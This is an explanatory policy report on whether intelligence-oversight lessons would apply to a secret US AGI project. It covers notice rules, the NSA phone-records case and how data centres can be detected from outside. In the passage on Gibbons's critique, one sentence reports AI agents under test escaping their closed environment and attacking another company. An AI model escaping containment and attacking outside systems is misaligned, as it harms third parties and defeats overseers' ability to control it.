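# Would lessons from intelligence oversight apply to a secret national AGI project?

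## What a classified AGI project would be, and why it is compared with intelligence agencies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are openly trying to build one. A classified AGI project would be a government-directed program to build one, with its work, results or existence kept secret by law. The United States has no publicly known program of this kind, but some analysts expect one, and a commission that advises Congress has asked for something close to it. Critics and defenders of the idea both cite the precedent of American intelligence agencies, which congressional committees, courts and inspectors have tried to oversee for half a century.

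### What the project would make, and what secrecy would do to it

Most of the work would go into training runs. Engineers start with a very large network of numbers, set more or less at random. Software feeds the network text, images or computer code, compares its prediction of what comes next with what did, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. In later rounds, the software rewards the network for completing tasks, such as writing a program that runs. The computing power, known as compute, comes from many thousands of specialized chips in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city.

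The project's product would be a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. Although the project would be physically large, the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, fit on storage that a person could carry. Engineers design the training procedure but don't choose the individual numbers, so they cannot tell from reading the file why the system behaves as it does.

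Classification is a legal restriction on information. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to the harm they expect from its disclosure. To see it, a person needs a clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a "need to know", meaning a job that requires that particular information. A special access program adds stricter rules than the classification level alone requires. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a private laboratory's own research stays outside the system until a contract or other arrangement brings it in. Much of the debate over how an AGI project might begin is about that arrangement.

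Once AGI work moves into a classified project, its scientists stop publishing. Customers, academic critics and rival firms, who find many of the faults in commercial AI systems, no longer see the product. An employee who takes a safety complaint to a newspaper may be committing a crime.

### Who has proposed or predicted one

The best-known forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, self-published in June 2024. It was a sudden success (Fortune 2025). In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge into the effort (the ironic quotation marks are his). He expects an arrangement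 like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, rather than literal nationalization. Researchers would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in a SCIF (a facility built to keep out eavesdroppers) and have less freedom to leave.

Much of his case is about theft. He argues that private companies cannot protect their models' weights against a determined Chinese espionage effort, so a company that reached superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would in effect hand it to Beijing. He also argues that no chief executive should command such power. He would place it under the constitutional chain of command, with courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, because those institutions have checked government power for hundreds of years.

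That argument assumes the same institutions would keep working inside a secret program, and Aschenbrenner spends little time on whether they would. In a footnote he says that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. (Harry Truman did not know as vice president, but his predecessor Henry Wallace did, and the War Department told a few congressional leaders in 1944 when it needed their help with the money.) Aschenbrenner advises against repeating that secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function.

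Politics has so far not gone as Aschenbrenner forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the monograph's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most of the technical ones he examined had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not started such a project using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027 and 2028. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, which gives him a financial interest in how people see AI's future.

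The most official version of the proposal is in the *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to obtain AGI. The Commission defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as systems that outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. It did not call for secrecy in that recommendation; readers infer it from the reference to the Manhattan Project, but a publicly funded "race" could as easily resemble the Apollo program. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, reported broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little interest among administration officials or members of Congress in regulating the industry.

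In looser versions, the state doesn't own a laboratory. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the government should be more deeply involved in private research for security reasons, because the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. This is a sweeping claim that readers without a clearance can hardly check. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, joins the Department of Energy, the national laboratories, universities and AI companies in building a shared computing platform for science. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investor newsletter, quotes the order's call for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the president announced the mission publicly, including its purpose and partners.

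The idea also has prominent opponents. Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (of the Center for AI Safety) argued in 2025 that a government-backed race to AGI could bring the superpowers into conflict. Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a ‘Manhattan Project’ for AGI* that they preferred research spread across governments, companies and universities.

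### Secret existence and secret results

These versions would hide different things, and the difference matters a good deal for oversight. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a small example of a document whose existence is public but whose content is partly secret. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, describes a six-page public memorandum with a classified annex. Very few people can read the annex, but a congressional committee can ask for it because its existence is public. By contrast, most members of Congress could not have asked about the Manhattan Project because they had never heard of it.

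When a program's existence is secret, overseers have to discover it before they can request a briefing, and people it harms can't sue without knowing who caused the harm. When only the results are secret, overseers know the program exists and can press for details about how capable the model is, what the safety tests showed, and what officials plan to do with it, though they may still not get them.

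A mixture of the two seems more likely than either alone, at least if Aschenbrenner is right that the government would work through contractors. The public might know that a company held a large defense contract, and might even see its data centers from the road, without knowing that it had trained a model far more capable than anything it sells.

### How things stood in November 2026

The nearest thing to a national AI office is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026. He put Jay Clayton in charge of it. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the American intelligence agencies. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had signed an order five days earlier requiring executive agencies to write "super intelligence" in many documents where they used to write "artificial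 intelligence". The Force's name is therefore not evidence that it is building superintelligence, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

The White House has released few details, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so most of what outsiders know comes from press accounts of the charter. The Force's members include the vice president and the secretary of defense. Its questions include whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Officials expect to keep relying mainly on industry to manage risk, according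 to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, and the Force may continue past its deadline or pass its functions to a government agency. A permanent office close to the intelligence director would be a more plausible home for classified AI work than a temporary panel, though no report suggests anyone is planning one. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5, partly to serve as the department's main point of contact with the Force, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

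The elections of November 2026 changed who will lead congressional oversight. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Scripps News' *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans* (2026) reported, and PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) called their House majority the largest since 1992. According to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026), Democrats will take control of the House on January 3 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, but the president can still veto new laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has already complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The Force's report will probably reach Washington a few weeks after Democrats take over the committees.

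The gain is smaller for a hidden project, because a committee must know enough to name a witness or document before it can demand either. The election did not require the executive branch to tell more members about its most sensitive programs.

### The case for the comparison, and a test for it

A classified AGI project would resemble an intelligence agency in its relationship with outsiders, although its staff would do very different daily work, running experiments on computers much as weapons scientists do. Secrecy prevents the public and the press from checking an agency. That job falls to a small number of cleared legislators, inspectors and lawyers, who depend on the agency for most of their information. Judges and members of Congress also tend to defer to officials who say that national security is at stake and who hold most of the evidence.

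Some of this deference already appears in the open debate about AI. Clayton told CNBC on September 30 that "super intelligence is a national security issue". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models in that interview. Singh objects that the Pentagon's memorandum treats an AI arms race as a settled fact although nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is ahead. Classification would make such claims even harder to question.

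The comparison with the atomic bomb is more popular, but Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear politics, criticizes it in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026). She grants that a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and a chief executive who decides to release a powerful model both show the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. But voters choose the president, who is also limited by impeachment, the 25th Amendment (which provides for replacing a president who cannot serve) and the military's refusal of unlawful orders, while company heads answer to investors. She also thinks the analogy fails on custody, because nuclear states work hard to prevent the theft and accidental use of their weapons, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. She cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing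 escaped their closed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Gibbons includes the Manhattan Project framing among the habits of thought that need examining, and recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Fear of that bomb drove the American program, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. A secret AGI project would probably rest on a similar estimate of Chinese progress that few people would be in a position to dispute. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece in Mint, argues that the government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science, and that the opposite is true of AI.

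History can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, holds that historical analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ substantially. To decide whether a lesson applies, it is better to identify the mechanism that made it true in its original setting, and check whether an AGI project would have the same mechanism, than to rely on general resemblance. For example, people often say that secret programs eventually come to light. Where this has been true of surveillance programs, it was because many employees knew about them, some objected, and documents could be taken out of the building. The lesson applies to an AGI project to the extent that the project shares those conditions.

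The test can also change the force of an objection. Guarding warheads works because they are countable physical objects that nobody needs to use from day to day. An AI company that sells access to its models has neither advantage. A classified project could at least keep its weights on a few guarded machines and sell nothing, so Gibbons's point about custody applies less to it than to the companies she has in mind, although a thief could still copy the weights without removing the original. Her point about elected presidents is also weaker for a classified project, which counts against the government. Elections and impeachment restrain a president because voters and Congress learn what he has done. A government project would be subject to the same constitutional checks, but if its existence were secret, most voters and members of Congress would not know there was a project to check.

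## How secret intelligence programs are overseen, and what that system assumes

American intelligence agencies answer to the president, Congress and the courts, but most checks on them begin with officials telling someone else what they are doing. The rules are strictest for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor acknowledged. One example is secretly paying a foreign political party.

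### From the president's signature to the new law

A covert action requires a presidential finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine in writing that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written version can follow up to 48 hours after the decision. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation, and it cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding. The written record makes it hard for a president to claim later that subordinates acted alone.

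The president must then report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. An exception, which *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (Erwin, 2013) traces to a 1980 law, lets the president tell only the "Gang of Eight" in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests. These are the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. The president must give them written reasons. Within 180 days, he must either open the finding to both full committees or explain again why he won't, and he can repeat the explanation indefinitely. Since 2010 he has also had to tell the other committee members that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms. The law also allows for cases with no prior notice, after which the president must inform the committees "in a timely fashion",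 a phrase the law does not define.

Ordinary spying does not require a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) distinguishes covert action, which hides who is responsible, from clandestine activity, which hides the act itself. For activities other than covert action, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant plans and failures. Each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, according to the Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). Officials sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each committee on the most sensitive activities. No statute provides for this "Gang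 of Four" briefing, but the committees have accepted it.

Members of Congress who hear about a program cannot veto it. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president does not need the committees' approval to begin one. Members can object privately, demand documents and try to cut off the money. The budget gives them strong formal power, because an intelligence agency may spend only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and not on anything for which Congress has refused funds. But between December 2004 and October 2010 Congress passed no intelligence authorization act, and the agencies relied on appropriations laws that treated their spending as authorized. The political scientist Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress's two main failings in this field are weak budgetary power and lack of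 expertise. After the September 11 attacks, reformers on the Senate committee wanted to combine the powers to authorize and appropriate spending, but the proposal was quietly dropped.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies, where they audit programs, investigate complaints and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The CIA has had an inspector general with statutory independence since 1989, and the intelligence agencies as a group have had one since 2010. The CIA's director may stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The inspectors' independence also depends on the president's restraint. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals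 unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Judicial oversight is narrower. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, has eleven federal judges, whom the chief justice selects. They decide whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, usually after hearing only the government's side. They don't review covert actions or weapons research, and they would have no authority over an AI training run unless the government wanted surveillance powers to collect data for it.

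When these checks fail, correction has usually come through exposure, followed by an inquiry and a new law. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) recounts, for example, how White House staff in the Iran-contra affair of the 1980s created a private organization, "The Enterprise", to run operations in Nicaragua that Congress had tried to stop. They denied its existence in person to the leaders of both intelligence committees. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986, and in 1991 Congress rewrote the covert action law into roughly its present form. The notice rules had been in force for six years when the staff lied to the committees, but they gave the committees no independent way to find out about the operations.

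### Inspection and complaint

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways Congress can oversee an agency to police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, to find violations and deter others. They read documents, commission studies, visit sites and hold hearings, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and then waits for complaints.

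Fire-alarm oversight is often more efficient, because a farmer who loses a subsidy will study the decision more closely than any senator would, and for free. So a committee that holds few hearings isn't necessarily neglecting its job. Political scientists have disputed how far Congress works this way. Johnson notes that Joel Aberbach's data pointed to more patrolling from the 1970s onward, at least in domestic policy.

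Secrecy removes most of the outside complaints and scrutiny that would alert Congress to a problem. People who don't know that an agency is recording their calls can't complain about it. Reporters and advocacy groups cannot examine the decision, and a satellite manufacturer with a grievance cannot take it to the public. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 1992 that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee", in an article that the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) discusses. According to an article in War on the Rocks, other committees get help from watchdog groups, lobbyists, think tanks and journalists, while the intelligence committees do most of their work out of public view.

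The intelligence committees hold fewer hearings than other committees, although one would expect them to monitor agencies more actively. Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005, both open and closed, against 77 by Energy and Commerce, 91 by Government Reform and 104 by the foreign affairs committee. She acknowledges that hearings are a rough measure of oversight, because nobody can count phone calls between staff and an agency may drop a bad idea because it fears a hearing. But her interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff led her to much the same conclusion. Voters rarely reward members for this work, and members can tell them little about it.

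Johnson's *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* argues that theories which find strong accountability in American government don't fit the secret agencies of the Cold War, where weak legislative review allowed serious damage to civil liberties. This evidence is consistent with the fire-alarm theory, under which limited inspection is sensible only when someone outside can raise the alarm.

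### The telephone records program, 2006 to 2015

For years the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and analyzes communications, collected records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records held the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. President George W. Bush authorized the collection in October 2001 without a court order. In 2006 his administration moved it under the surveillance court, so the program's history after that is a fair test of the full oversight system.

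- May 24, 2006: The court approves the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argues that all call records are relevant, because analysts cannot know in advance which they will need. The court renews its approval about every 90 days.
- 2010 and 2011: Congress extends section 215. The administration prepares classified papers about the program for members to read before the votes, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee does not pass the paper on to the rest of the House.
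- May 26, 2011: Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warns that Americans will be angry when they learn how the government secretly interprets the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules prevent him from saying what the interpretation is.
- March 12, 2013: At a public hearing, Wyden asks James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collects any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper says it does not, at least not "wittingly".
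- June 5, 2013: *The Guardian* publishes a secret order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it.
- December 2013: Two federal judges reach opposite conclusions about whether the program is lawful.
- January 23, 2014: The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concludes by three votes to two that section 215 does not authorize the program. It finds no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.
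- May 7, 2015: A federal appeals court in New York rules that the program goes beyond what section 215 allows.
- June 2, 2015: President Obama signs the USA FREEDOM Act, which ends the bulk collection and leaves the records with the telephone companies. It also provides for outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases.
- November 29, 2015: The ban takes effect.

The formal oversight system had operated. Judges approved the collection more than thirty times before the leak, the intelligence committees knew about it, and Congress extended the law twice. But nobody opposed to the program could argue against it in court, and until August 2013, after the leak, the surveillance court had not written a full opinion explaining why section 215 allowed it. The appeals court rejected the claim that Congress had endorsed the secret interpretation by extending the law, because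 so few people could have known about it.

The leak gave outsiders standing to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. After the leak four months later, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that it was a Verizon customer and that Verizon's records were going to the NSA, and it sued within a week. A new law followed almost exactly two years after the leak. The seven years before the leak had brought internal corrections but no public debate about whether the program should exist.

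The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975–76 led by Frank Church of Idaho, followed a similar course, but the abuses were much worse. Until then, Congress had done little to review the agencies. Johnson quotes Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer, telling the CIA's director in 1973, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" In late 1974, articles in the *New York Times* accused the CIA of spying inside the United States. Investigators then found assassination plots, illegal opening of mail, drug experiments and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. The FBI had run smear campaigns, called Cointelpro, against civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. The permanent intelligence committees, the surveillance court and the oversight law of 1980 came out of this period. Reformers had wanted a 276-page charter for the agencies, but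 it shrank to a three-page act. The act's preamble also seemed to let a president disregard the reporting rules if they interfered with his constitutional duties.

### What the system takes for granted

No statute sets out the conditions under which these checks can work. The rules and their history suggest six.

An intelligence program leaves few traces that outsiders can see. Neither a telephone company's customers nor its neighbors could have noticed that it was copying call records to the NSA. The law therefore relies heavily on the executive branch to notify overseers of its programs. If outsiders could detect a program, overseers would depend less on the honesty of the people running it.

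Many insiders know about a secret program, however, and some disapprove. Large agencies circulate documents, employ contractors and move staff between posts, so someone with access to a troubling program will eventually object to it. The burglars who first exposed Cointelpro in 1971 found its papers in a small FBI office in Pennsylvania.

Secret intelligence methods have little commercial use. Companies have no reason to tap foreign leaders' telephones, so no open industry is developing similar tools, and keeping the work secret costs the economy little. Outsiders therefore also have no similar product from which to judge what an agency can do. Encryption is an exception, because academics and companies have developed strong codes openly since the 1970s, and the NSA has lost much of its control over the field.

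The notice rules largely assume that overseers will understand a program once they are told about it. Wyden didn't need technical training to see why a list of everyone's calls was troubling, but even for that program the assumption was shaky. According to Zegart, only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009–10 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, and a former Senate chairman thought that learning the basics took half of an eight-year term on the committee. The surveillance court didn't learn until 2009 that the NSA had been inaccurately describing how it handled the call records.

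The oversight system assumes that a program changes slowly. The court could renew much the same order every 90 days for years, and a member of Congress briefed in 2007 would still have had a fair idea of the program in 2012. Annual budgets and 180-day reviews suit a program that changes little within those periods.

Finally, the system assumes that someone can stop the harm and repair part of it. The NSA could end its bulk collection on a date set by Congress. After the revelations of 1975, Congress compensated the family of Frank Olson, an Army scientist who had died in 1953 after the CIA secretly gave him LSD. People whose careers the FBI ruined seldom recovered them, but the damage had limits, and the institutions that had to respond to it were still intact.

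### Which law would cover an AGI project

Congress wrote its rules for secret programs to cover particular agencies and activities, without mentioning AGI. Which rules applied to a secret AGI project would depend on where the president put the project and what the project did.

The finding requirement probably would not apply to building the system. The U.S. Code defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Training a model in Texas doesn't easily fit that definition, even if officials hope the result will alter the balance of power. If it did, much secret weapons research would need a finding too. Using the finished model to sabotage a foreign laboratory's computers would be closer to the definition, but "traditional military activities" are exempt, and the Pentagon might claim that exemption. The finding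 requirement, the strictest form of presidential accountability, could therefore apply only after the system existed.

Other notice rules would apply sooner. Most of them concern special access programs or the intelligence agencies' own version, called controlled access programs.

| Where the project sits | Who in Congress is normally told | Narrowest notice the statute provides for | Wait before starting |
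|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, any agency | Both intelligence committees | Gang of Eight; exceptionally, nobody until afterward | None |
| Controlled access program of an intelligence agency | Intelligence and appropriations committees; four chamber leaders | No smaller group named | Notice first, but no fixed wait |
| Pentagon special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | Sensitive details only to chairs and senior minority members | 30 days |
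| Special access program of the nuclear weapons agency | Same committees | Same, when the agency waives full reporting | 30 days, but the agency can waive it |
| Special access program of most other departments | Four chamber leaders and several committees | The same group | 30 days |
| Sensitive program outside all of these | Four chamber leaders | The same four people | 30 days, and a briefing before any spending |

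An intelligence agency running the project would have to tell a fairly wide group in Congress. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to give notice before creating such a program and to brief Congress at least twice a year. Since December 2024, an agency must also give notice before moving a capability from one of these programs into another secret compartment, unless it is dealing with an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization. This rule would help Congress track a project that kept changing its name and compartment. But it applies only if the project began as a controlled access program, and a general-purpose AI laboratory might not.

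The Pentagon is a more likely home for the project if the government works through large contracts, as Aschenbrenner expects. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the defense committees. The secretary of defense may leave information out of the regular reports if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information and his reasons to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, which is at most twelve people, counting the appropriations subcommittees. This exception does not cover the 30-day notice, but the section doesn't specify how much the notice must contain. According to an editorial note to the section, the annual reports on these programs ended on December 31, 2021, under an earlier law. If they have not resumed, the initial notice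 matters even more.

The committees have some protection against being excluded later. Another provision of the U.S. Code forbids the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction.

At the Department of Energy, which runs the openly announced Genesis Mission, the rules could differ from one laboratory to the next. Los Alamos and Livermore are overseen by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, the head of that agency can waive the 30-day wait itself. A program elsewhere in the department would generally come under section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which requires notice to the chamber leaders, the committees responsible for the department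 and the main government oversight committee in each chamber. A waiver under that section does not reduce the number of people informed, since the same committees still receive the omitted information.

A project run from the White House might be disclosed to the fewest members of Congress. In March 2022 Congress passed a catch-all rule, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which extends to programs created at the president's direction. Without it, a program might have gone entirely unreported to Congress. But the rule requires notice only to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the speaker and minority leader of the House. None of them has to sit on a committee that handles intelligence, defense or science, and all of them have duties across a whole chamber.

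Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory where the ordinary classification rules would not apply. The act would not cover an AGI project as such, because an AI model is not nuclear weapons data, but it could cover weapons information used to train a model or produced by one.

The act also created an unusual overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers. From 1946 to 1977 it supervised the nuclear program and wrote legislation for it. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used for the intelligence committees. When Congress abolished the joint committee, the right to be informed passed to the ordinary committees responsible for nuclear matters. No comparable committee exists for AI, so a secret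 project would report to whichever members oversaw its host agency.

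## Whether the project could be hidden: chips, buildings and electricity

An AGI project might leave far more traces for outsiders to detect than an intelligence program does, because training a frontier model takes machines, buildings and electricity on an industrial scale. The evidence mostly suggests that no government could keep the existence of a very large new site secret for long, but it does not show the same for what happens inside.

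### Why training leaves traces

The telephone companies only had to copy records they already held, but to train a frontier model, a developer must first obtain tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones. Chips turn virtually all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs large chillers or cooling towers, which normally stand outdoors. It also needs a grid connection or its own power plant. All of this takes money and workers to build.

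Outsiders have been able to work out a lot about Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, follows the site through satellite images, drone photographs and company documents. According to its *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land in February 2025. By September the images showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, and several gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. A company filing for investors puts the first group of chips at 210 MW, close to the estimate from the chillers. By June 2026 the site had reached an estimated 946 MW.

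About 80 percent of the estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outside estimates of a classified project would probably be rougher, because it would file nothing for investors. The lower precision would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a large site exists.

### From megawatts to chips

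Analysts often measure computing capacity in units of one chip, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server. At that rate, the 946 MW that Epoch still reported for Colossus 2 in September 2026 would run about 730,000 H100s. Epoch puts the site's computing capacity higher, at the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, because the site uses newer chips that do more work per watt.

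Electricity figures can also overstate a site's computing capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 MW, enough to run some 130,000 H100s. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that its chips are equivalent to only 81,000 H100s, revised down from 89,000 in November. An analyst who knew only the electricity figures would put Horinger at 18 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts it at 7 percent. Power therefore indicates a site's size fairly well, but an analyst also needs to know which chips are inside to make a good estimate of its computing capacity.

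The one comparable building used for surveillance is the data center that the NSA opened in Utah in the early 2010s. Press reports at the time put its power draw at about 65 MW, enough to run 50,000 H100s and about a fifteenth of the figure for Colossus 2. The center used water for cooling, so even this much smaller site showed up in municipal water records. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked the city of Bluffdale for the records, the NSA objected that anyone who knew the water use could work out the center's computing power. In 2014 a state committee ordered the city to release the records.

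A national AGI project could be far larger. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* what the United States could build by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of its economy as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak (about $122 billion a year today) or on the Apollo program (about $244 billion). Three years at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the chips in the country, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, is about 10,000 times the number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

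They calculated that such a project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They were estimating what is physically possible. They did not predict that the government would do it or say how secret the project would be.

| Site or plan | Power | Cost | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA data center, Utah | 65 MW | About $1.5 billion to build | Not public |
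| Huawei, Horinger (November 2026) | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2, first phase (October 2025) | 239 MW | $9.1 billion | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 1.11 million |
| Berg and Ho's hypothetical project (end of 2027) | 7,400 MW | $230–244 billion a year | 27 million |

A secret site would also be one of many large data centers. By November 2026, a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic use, had passed Colossus 2, reaching about 1,037 MW, compared with the average of about 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses.

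### What the detection methods can find

Most research on finding hidden data centers concerns how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a treaty to limit AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that a country could use without the other's permission: satellite and aerial imagery, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider none of these foolproof, but hope that several used together would cover each other's gaps.

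Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of methods. They give "High" to visual satellite imagery, infrared imagery, human sources and financial intelligence, and think governments could have all four working within a year. A "High" rating means that a method faces no major technical obstacle, not that it would probably find a hidden site. The ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings.

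Satellite images are the best way to find a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that they reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW data center can be quite small, but it has the cooling towers or large chiller plant of a much bigger building. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data center looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which a program classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images add evidence that a site is running, because a data center gives off steady heat day and night.

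Electricity records can reveal the same steady demand. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have used electricity consumption to check China's reported growth, but expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart have doubts about relying on power, partly because a government need not draw a large supply from the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts. Chips' performance per watt also rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, capacity that needs 130 MW today will need only about 32 MW in three years.

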